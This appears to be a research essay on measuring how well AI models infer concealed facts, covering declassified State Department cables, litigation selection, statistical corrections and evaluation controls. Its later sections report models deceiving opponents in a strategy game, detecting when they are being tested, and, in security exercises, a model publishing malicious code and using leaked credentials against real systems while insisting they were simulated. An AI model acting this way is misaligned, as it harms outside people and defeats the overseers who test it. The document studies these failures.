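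Researchers trained a combination of seven algorithms on 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s to predict how officials had originally classified each one, using its words, subject, sender and recipient. The combination identified 90% of the classified cables with a false-positive rate below 11%, so officials' decisions were far from random. Cables about military operations and international negotiations were the most likely to be classified, along with those to and from senior officials.

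But classifying a cable and releasing it decades later are separate decisions, and the results for release are mixed. Archivists had withdrawn another 410,539 cables, releasing only details such as the date and subject. Of these, 5.2% had originally been marked Secret, compared with 5.3% of the released cables, so by this measure the reviewers had hardly favored harmless records. Many of the withdrawn cables contained personal information, which has little to do with national security.

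A more worrying gap is that the electronic text is missing for 128,026 cables that the department was supposed to preserve. It is missing for 22% of the Secret cables but only 6.5% of those in the two least sensitive categories. For one special category used by the most senior officials, only 38% of the texts survive. The National Archives says the department lost some texts in transfers between computer systems and deliberately deleted others. Most of the missing texts date from 1975 and 1976, and the gaps stopped when Henry Kissinger left office as secretary of state. Souza and colleagues caution that the data can't show anyone's motive.

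### Lawsuits and settlements

Courts release records without asking whether they would embarrass a government, but the parties decide which disputes get far enough to produce them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose that a customer is suing a manufacturer. Let J be the sum at stake, P the customer's own estimate of the chance of winning and D the manufacturer's estimate of the same chance. Each side would spend C on a trial. The customer will settle for anything above PJ − C, and the manufacturer will pay anything up to DJ + C. They go to trial only if the first amount is larger than the second, which means

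(P − D)J > 2C.

With $1 million at stake and costs of $150,000 each, the case will go to trial only if the customer's estimate of their chance of winning exceeds the manufacturer's by more than 0.3. If the company's emails plainly show that it hid a defect, both sides will put the customer's chance at around 0.95 and settle. If the emails plainly clear the company, both estimates will be low, and the two sides will settle or the customer will give up. Only a borderline case is likely to produce estimates as far apart as 0.7 and 0.3. Priest and Klein concluded that as both sides get better at predicting the court, the cases that still go to trial are closer to the borderline, and plaintiffs win about half of them. This holds whether 10% or 90% of accused companies were at fault.

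The result changes when one side has more to lose. Suppose a defeat would cost the manufacturer $5 million because other customers would then sue. If it puts its chance of losing at D, it would pay up to $(5D + 0.15) million to settle. A customer who puts the chance of winning at 0.7 wants at least $0.55 million, so the case reaches trial only if D is below 0.08. The manufacturer then fights only the cases it is almost sure to win, and the incriminating documents stay in the files of the cases it settled.

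Critics have challenged the prediction of 50%. Theodore Eisenberg, in *Testing the Selection Effect* (1990), found that win rates in American federal courts varied widely by type of case. Steven Shavell argued in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that the prediction fails when one side knows something the other doesn't. One side normally does when a fact is concealed, and the bias can then be extreme.

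Suppose that half of the accused companies have a damning internal memo and would lose at trial 80% of the time, while the others would lose 20% of the time. A company that loses pays $1 million, a trial costs each side $100,000, and the customers can't tell which companies have memos. A company with a memo expects a trial to cost it $900,000, and one without expects $300,000. If every customer demands $850,000 to settle, the companies with memos pay and the others go to court. The customers average $475,000 this way, more than the $300,000 they would get by demanding the most that every company would accept. But a tester who relied on the trial records would wrongly conclude that none of the accused companies had a memo.

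In real American lawsuits, customers can usually force the company to hand over such a memo before trial, and so learn much of what only the company knew. The public may still not see it, because the two sides often exchange documents under a confidentiality order, and a memo enters the public record only if someone files it and the judge leaves it unsealed.

Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee defended a more limited use of court data in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014). They argued that selection distorts win rates but still leaves them informative, because they tend to rise when the law becomes more favorable to plaintiffs. Measuring a model's accuracy on corporate secrets requires more than this, because the tester must know which secrets the settlements kept hidden.

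### Company filings

Mandatory filings have less of this problem. A listed American company has to report its quarterly profit or loss, and the public can see if it misses the deadline. Information the forms don't require stays hidden, such as why a project failed or what the directors said about it. Companies may also black out parts of the contracts they file if those parts are not material and the company normally keeps them private. Most private companies publish no accounts.

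A company preparing to sell shares for the first time can back out before its accounts become public, because it doesn't have to publish its prospectus until shortly before it starts marketing the shares. If Anthropic had dropped its plans in September 2026, the accounts in the worked example would probably have stayed private. Companies often postpone a sale when business is bad, so the released records of first-time sellers overrepresent good results. A tester can avoid this bias by using companies that are already listed, but this leaves out the more secretive ones.

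### Correcting a biased score

If the tester knows how likely each kind of secret was to be released, a standard method from survey research can correct the bias. It weights each released secret by one divided by its release rate. In the example of 1,000 secrets, damaging secrets had a 10% chance of release, so each released one counts as ten. Harmless secrets had a 60% chance, so each released one counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The 30 released damaging secrets then count as 300 and the 420 released harmless ones as 700. The model that always answers "harmless" now scores 700 out of 1,000, which matches its true accuracy of 70% across all the secrets.

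The correction makes the result less precise, because so much now depends on 30 items. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000²/(30 × 10² + 420 × 1.67²) ≈ 240.

The 450 weighted items are thus about as informative as 240 unweighted ones would be.

Weighting also depends on using the right release rates. If the tester thinks the government releases 20% of its damaging secrets when the true rate is 10%, the 30 items count as only 150, and the model appears to score 700/850, or 82%. If the tester guesses 5%, it appears to score 54%. Where the true rate is zero, as it may be for the names of living informants, weighting can't help because there are no released items to weight. The released secrets of each kind must also be typical of that kind. If the 30 damaging secrets came out because reporters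 had already uncovered most of the story, they will be easier for a model to work out than the 270 that stayed hidden.

Without the rates, the tester can only work out a range. Let r be the share of secrets released and a the model's accuracy on them. The model might be wrong on every unreleased secret or right on every one, so its accuracy on the whole set lies between

ra and ra + (1 − r).

In the example, r is 0.45 and a is 0.933, so the true accuracy of the model that always says "harmless" could be anywhere from 42% to 97%. The better model's range is 36% to 91%. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the test can't show which model is better.

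Even this requires knowing that 550 secrets are still hidden. If there are another 1,000 the tester doesn't know about, the first range widens to between 21% and 98.5%. In practice, Glomar responses make it hard to know how many secrets are still hidden.

### Choosing the questions before the files open

Supporters of the test can reply that scheduled releases avoid most of these problems if the tester picks files at random from the list of those due to open and records the model's answers before they open. That way, nobody chooses a file because it turned out to be interesting. The tester also knows how many questions there were and can count those without a record as missing instead of leaving them out. Keeping the questions private until the review is over would stop them from influencing the reviewers.

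This works very well for some collections. Suppose a tester had drawn one question from each of a random sample of the 1998 cables, everything the State Department cleared had become public, and a model had scored 80% on the questions from released cables. With r = 0.98, its accuracy on the whole sample would have to be between 78.4% and 80.4%, a range narrow enough for the tester to ignore the uncertainty.

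But it is small only because the question is about the average cable, which is dull. The department withheld 2% of the cables, or about 2,400. Suppose that 4,000 cables contained something damaging and that all the withheld ones came from this group. Then 60% of the damaging cables stayed hidden. If the model scored 80% on the other 1,600, its accuracy on all 4,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. A high overall release rate therefore doesn't help much in measuring accuracy on the secrets that governments try hardest to keep, which are the ones that concern arms inspectors and auditors.

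Choosing files in advance also can't restore records that nobody kept. By 2006 the State Department's electronic files held 27 million records. Archivists kept everything under 93 subject headings, such as political and military affairs, and used samples to decide which of the other 95 were worth preserving. They discarded mainly routine visa, personnel and financial records, but Souza and colleagues point out that even an innocuous travel booking can be for someone on a sensitive mission.

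Release dates can also slip. Agencies may delay tapes and other media that are hard to review by up to five years, and records they overlooked by up to three. The tester has to set a deadline in advance and treat records released after it as missing. Otherwise the score will at first reflect mainly the easy cases, then keep changing for years as more records are released.

### Records that are wrong or misleading

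A record can also be released on time and in full and still be false. From March 1969 to May 1970, the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, and the Air Force falsified its reports to place the strikes in South Vietnam. A tester who used those reports to grade the question "Did American aircraft bomb Cambodia in 1969?" would have marked the right answer wrong. The truth came out in 1973, after a former officer who had helped falsify the reports told the Senate.

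Random errors in the records do limited harm. If a share e of them is wrong and a model's true accuracy is a, it scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of the records are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86% and a perfect one scores 95%, so the models stay in the same order. False records like the Air Force's distort the results more, because they repeat the cover story. If 10 out of 100 records are false in this way, the test rewards credulity instead of penalizing it, because a model that believes every official statement scores ten points higher on those records than one that recognizes the false statements.

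Officials also leave things out when they expect others to read what they write. In December 1975 President Gerald Ford and Kissinger met Indonesia's president, Suharto, in Jakarta. The electronic text of the cable about the meeting is among those missing from the State Department's database, but a paper copy survived. The government released it in full in 2001, revealing that Ford had approved Suharto's plan to conquer East Timor. Kissinger, who knew that using American weapons for this would break American law, advised presenting the invasion as self-defense. Later that month he complained about another cable that apparently confirmed the violation, saying "Everything on paper will be used against me," a fear that gave him good reason to write less down.

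Gaps in the records can be systematic even when nobody lies. Souza and colleagues compared how often cables from 1977 and 1978 mentioned human rights. The rate was 5.96% for ten South American countries and 0.85% for nine countries in and around the Middle East, although the independent group Freedom House rated the two regions as about equally repressive. The diplomats wrote less about abuses in countries where the United States was competing hardest with the Soviet Union. A tester who treated the lack of mentions as evidence that abuses hadn't happened would wrongly conclude that there was little to report.

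Comparing records from parties with opposing interests is the best protection against misleading records. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that the secret protocol of 1939 existed, and a tester relying only on its official publications would have scored the question incorrectly for fifty years. The captured German files showed that the protocol existed, and the original Soviet copy, which the Russian government published in 1992, confirmed it. But few secrets have two independent sets of records, so requiring both would leave the tester with even fewer questions.

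## What a high score would show

If the records are accurate and the tester has kept the answers from the model, a high score would show that the model gave good probabilities, but the tester would not yet know how it arrived at them.

A hypothetical test item concerns whether a defense ministry has a secret missile program. The packet contains an unexplained line in the ministry's budget, a planning application for an engine test stand at a remote site, and a transcript in which the minister refuses to discuss either. The model gives a probability of 0.8, and the ministry's files later show that the program existed.

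The model may have inferred the program from the evidence, since few other projects need an engine test stand. Or it may have relied on the base rate. If four out of five ministries of this kind have such a program, 0.8 is a good answer even from a model that hasn't read the packet. The model may also have considered why the minister would refuse to answer, and concluded that he was probably protecting a program.

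A good analyst does all of this. But the base rate can't help an arms inspector choose between two similar ministries, and reasoning from secrecy goes wrong whenever people are secretive about something else or out of habit. To know how useful a model would be to the inspector, a tester therefore has to find out which kind of reasoning produced the score.

### Four controls

The tester can do this by changing what the model receives and asking again in a fresh session. The table gives invented answers for three models that each use only one kind of reasoning.

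| What the model receives | Relies on the evidence | Relies on the base rate | Relies on signs of secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full packet | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The question without the packet | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The packet without the planning application | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The packet with an application for a grain store instead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The packet of a similar ministry that refused to comment but had no program | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

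Of the three models, only the base-rate model gives the same answer without the packet. A model that had memorized the record would also do this, so the tester has to rule out memorization. Removing the planning application but keeping the minister's refusal separates the other two. Replacing the application with one for a grain store should lower the first model's confidence well below its starting point. The confidence of the model that relies on secrecy won't change, or may rise if the model interprets the grain store as a cover story.

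Each control has difficulties. The tester has to know which document is decisive before removing it, and removing documents one at a time can be misleading. Suppose the packet also contains a job advertisement for rocket engineers, and either document alone would raise the model's answer from 0.3 to 0.8. Removing just one leaves the answer at 0.8, so the tester might conclude that neither document affected it. The Shapley value, which Zhang and colleagues used to weigh the claims in an explanation, avoids this mistake by averaging each document's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. The first document added contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets an average weight of 0.25.

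The ministry never applied to build a grain store, so the altered packet has no true answer to score the reply against. The tester can only check whether the reply moved in the right direction and by a sensible amount. The altered packet also has to be convincing, and a model that knows the region may notice that nobody grows grain there.

Cases where nobody was hiding anything have true answers, but released files contain few of them. Likely sources include weapons inspections, audits that cleared a company, and cabinet minutes in which ministers rejected a proposal. These cases also have to closely resemble the ones that involve concealment. If nobody ever suspected the innocent ministries, a model could identify them from the lack of press coverage without judging the evidence.

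### Why a test of real secrets rewards suspicion

A test that includes only cases with a secret favors models that always give a high probability of one. The table compares the average Brier scores (lower is better) of a model that answers 0.95 to every question and one that answers 0.8 when there is a secret and 0.2 when there isn't.

| Cases in the test | Always answers 0.95 | Answers 0.8 or 0.2 correctly |
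| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 real secrets | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 50 real secrets, 50 innocent cases | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 10 real secrets, 90 innocent cases | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The model that can't distinguish guilt from innocence scores much better when the test includes only real secrets. Selective release of records can skew a test in the same direction, but here the tester causes the skew by choosing only famous cases of concealment. Training a model on such a collection would teach it to answer that something was concealed.

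With innocent cases in the test, the tester can also calculate AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher answer to a randomly chosen real secret than to a randomly chosen innocent case, with ties counting as half. The model that always answers 0.95 ties every time and gets 0.5, the same as guessing, while the other model gets 1. The tester still needs the Brier score, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, and a model that answered 0.02 for every real secret and 0.01 for every innocent case would also get 1.

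Even a discerning model can produce mostly false suspicions when real secrets are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of the sites that are hiding something and 10% of those that aren't. In a test with 50 of each, it flags 45 guilty sites and 5 innocent ones, so 90% of its accusations are right. If an inspector uses it on 1,000 sites, of which 20 are hiding something, it flags 18 guilty sites and 98 innocent ones, so only 16% of its accusations are right. That may be accurate enough for deciding where to send inspectors, but it is far too inaccurate to justify sanctions.

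### Silence as evidence

The minister's refusal to comment is weak evidence, but it does count for something. Suppose that a model starts with a probability of 0.3 that the program exists. Reporters ask the ministry about it and get no denial. If there is a program, the chance of no denial is 0.9, because a lie might come out later. If there isn't, the chance is 0.5, because many ministries won't discuss weapons at all. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program is now

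(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27/0.62 ≈ 0.44.

If the ministry had issued a denial, the probability would have fallen to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.35), or about 0.08. The average of 0.44 and 0.08, weighted by how likely each response was, is the original 0.3. Silence can therefore raise the probability only if a denial would have lowered it. As another check, the tester can run the item once with a denial in the packet and once without. A model that raises its probability in both versions is making a mistake, whatever the record shows.

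Repeated silence is easy to overcount. If five newspapers ask the same question and the ministry ignores them all, it probably made one decision not to comment, so the five silences are little more evidence than one. A model might instead apply the factor of 0.9/0.5 five times, which would wrongly raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.89.

The absence of a record isn't evidence for a claim if the record would be just as likely to be absent were the claim false. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's software project and maintained that the developer was a fictional part of the exercise. When the researchers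 later asked why it thought so, one of its rarer arguments was that the developer's account wasn't on the list of forbidden targets. But nobody would think to list an unrelated stranger, so the omission wasn't evidence that the developer was fictional.

In *What LLM models speculate about themselves*, the blogger sphelps asked several models in May 2026 what they could infer about the world from the conversation alone. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded with high confidence that the economy was running normally enough to support consumer AI products, partly because its instructions had no "disruption-shaped hole." It also had positive evidence, such as references to sports leagues and weather tools. The lack of any mention of a disruption adds much to that evidence only if Anthropic would have mentioned one in a chatbot's instructions.

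Someone who expects others to draw conclusions from their silence can prevent it by staying silent in every case. If the ministry never comments on any weapon, the chance of no denial is 1 whether or not the weapon exists, so the probability stays at 0.3. American agencies do much the same when they refuse to say whether records exist. The drawback is that the ministry can't deny false rumors either.

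A ministry willing to lie can instead deny real programs exactly as often as it would deny imaginary ones, which is half the time in this example. If it denies real programs more often than that, a denial becomes evidence that the program exists. An analyst who knows that the ministry denies 80% of its real programs should raise the probability to 0.41 after a denial and lower it to 0.15 after silence. In practice, analysts have to guess the policy from past cases, and may have only a few. They can learn the most from silence when the people keeping the secret haven't thought about what it reveals, or can't get their staff to follow one rule.

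### Opponents who can respond

Released records can't show how well a model copes with someone who adapts to it, because the people in them have already acted, but games can. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes 54 matches between pairs of language models from a pool of 15, played on a board of 13 by 7 squares. Each player sees only the squares near its own units and buildings and never learns how much uranium the opponent has. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear bomb, which requires 25 units of uranium, a finished silo and knowledge of where the enemy base is. Players can also send each other short messages, which can be false.

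Ricci didn't tell the models to deceive anyone, but they often didn't mention what mattered most. When a player built a silo, its message that turn mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time, and 36% of the time it was a bland remark about things like the economy. By comparison, players announced new tanks 41% of the time. However, a program classified the messages by keyword, and a model that didn't mention its silo may have had other things to report.

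The messages also show that an opponent's tone can be weak evidence. Of the 168 messages that losing players sent in the last few turns of nuclear and military matches, 47 contained a threat or a boast, compared with 46 of the 168 that winners sent. Under the same rule used for the ministry's silence, a threat or boast multiplies the odds that its sender is losing by 47/46, or about 1.02, so it is almost useless as a sign of either strength or desperation.

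In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro offered GLM 5.2 a draw, saying it had a working silo and 25 units of uranium when it actually had 24. GLM, which had only 11, found the claim credible and accepted. In a test against records, GLM's belief that DeepSeek had enough uranium would count against it. But accepting was probably sensible, because DeepSeek needed just one more unit and a draw was better than a loss. Live strategy depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on whether a belief is true, and a test that scores only probabilities doesn't measure how well a model weighs those consequences.

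Games have several advantages over archives. The replay records everything both sides did, so nobody selects what to release, and a new match can't be in the training data. There are also plenty of innocent cases, since on most turns nobody is building a silo. A tester could stop a match, ask a model whether its opponent has a silo, and score the answer from the replay. Ricci suggests a similar test that measures, turn by turn, the gap between what a model says it believes and what is on the board. The existing results are a cruder guide. The game rejected 5.6% of the models' actions as illegal, and about 58% of those errors, such as trying to attack a unit that had gone, came from a wrong picture of the hidden board. These mistakes are more about where things are than about what the opponent wants.

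Nobody knows whether a model that does well in this game would also do well on archives, or the reverse. Ricci leaves transfer to other tasks for later work, and with between 3 and 15 matches per model, the game can't yet rank the models reliably. There is good reason to expect models to do somewhat worse in live settings than on archives, because the officials in old files were hiding things from the human analysts of their day. If an intelligence service started using a model that read meaning into refusals to comment, its targets would change their policy, and the model's record on old refusals would no longer show how well it could interpret new ones. But a live investigator can ask new questions and send someone to look, which nobody can do with a fixed packet.

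### What models infer about their own situation

A tester often also conceals from the model that the conversation is a test. The model can sometimes work this out by situational inference, which means using indirect signs to infer one's circumstances, including what others are not saying. Such signs may include how the tester set up the conversation.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests in each type of standard test it covered, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

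Models also seem to distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six open-weight models, a simple classifier reading the models' internal states could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were talking to real users still put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%.

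These results show that models can detect tests, but much of the skill looks like knowledge of base rates. Williams and colleagues read GPT-5.2's reasoning and found that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Conversations with those features usually are tests, so a model can recognize them without reasoning about what the tester is hiding. In the study by Li and colleagues, every model that judged the transcripts of real use rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. About 11% of the variation in the judgments was explained by which model had written the transcript, so style also affected the answers.

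Researchers can use matched cases here too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare with its tests. The comparison helps show whether a model is reacting to the task or to the artificial surroundings. A model may recognize some tasks as tests however realistic the surroundings are, because nobody yet lets AI models do anything so risky.

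Researchers often search a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that finding none doesn't show that the model is unaware. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason at length before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behavior didn't clearly suggest that they hadn't noticed. If a model stays silent 99% of the time when it knows it is being tested and 100% of the time when it doesn't, its silence is almost no evidence that it is unaware.

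### When models took the real world for a test

Models also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

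In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model maintained that all of this was simulated. When it found signs that the internet was real, it usually took them as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

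Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had described the evidence as coming from a real system after only 1% of its actions and as part of the simulation after 72%. After the rest, it didn't address the question. The 79% and 1% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model didn't. But the gap is so large that the context of the task must account for much of it.

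The investigators also ran a version of the altered-packet control. They rewound the transcript to just before the model committed to its plan, edited the evidence to make the internet look more real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

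Järviniemi and colleagues at the AI Security Institute found a similar gap between answers and actions when they replayed their own incident in a simulator. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even after they added 16 clarifications to its notes that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked it directly, with the same notes, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they gave that answer.

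This is the most awkward finding in the recent literature for a test against released records. In such a test, the model answers separate questions and has no stake in the answers, much like the questions that produced the 79% figure. An auditor or investigator would use the model on a long task with a goal, under conditions closer to those that produced the 1%. A model could do very well on archives and still misread evidence when one reading would let it finish its work and the other would make it stop. A tester could look for this by giving the model a job that depends on the answer, such as completing a deal that it must abandon if the other company is insolvent, and comparing its conclusion with its answer to the plain question.

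Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the developer, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was fictional. In one, the models took agreement about the date among several independent websites as a sign of a high-quality simulation, though disagreement would have been better evidence of a simulation. American analysts similarly took a lack of evidence as a sign of skilled concealment before the Iraq war.

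The cases the models learned from may be part of the explanation. Anthropic found no definite cause, but it points out that many of its training exercises are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that a situation is simulated whenever they are uncertain. If so, the models learned a base rate from a collection with too few real situations. A model trained on a collection of real secrets would likewise infer secrets too often.

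### Useful skill or warning sign

People who want to use AI for investigation and forecasting would benefit from models that can work out what others are hiding. The security incidents are another argument for such models. Anthropic had mistakenly told its models something false, and a model that weighed the evidence properly would have discovered the mistake and stopped. One of its internal research models eventually did this when it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and ended its attack. When the investigators reran that moment, however, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. On this view, a model that believes whatever its overseers tell it is dangerous, because overseers are sometimes wrong.

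The opposing view is that an AI system shouldn't guess what its overseers have chosen to withhold. Overseers sometimes need to hide from a model that they are testing it, since a model that can tell might behave well only during tests. Models' suspicion that they are being tested already appears to make results harder to interpret. In simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

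Models can also draw conclusions about the companies that make them. In the conversations that sphelps published, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed an instruction about how to discuss advertising and inferred that Anthropic had been under public pressure on the subject. GPT-5.5 inferred from similar instructions that OpenAI expected users to worry about whether advertisers influenced its answers. These are plausible guesses about the companies' unstated concerns, but nobody has checked them, and sphelps admits having no direct evidence that the models described their instructions accurately.

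The two views are about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A high score on archives would show that a model can infer what people conceal, which is what an investigator needs. It wouldn't show that the model is inclined to infer what its overseers conceal, or that it would behave differently if it succeeded. The worry would be stronger if practice on old secrets also made models better at detecting tests. In an experiment that nobody appears to have tried, researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on questions about concealed facts and another on the same number of ordinary forecasting questions, then give both copies the transcripts from EvalDetectBench. If the first copy became clearly better at spotting tests and the second didn't, developers would have a reason to keep questions about secrets out of training.
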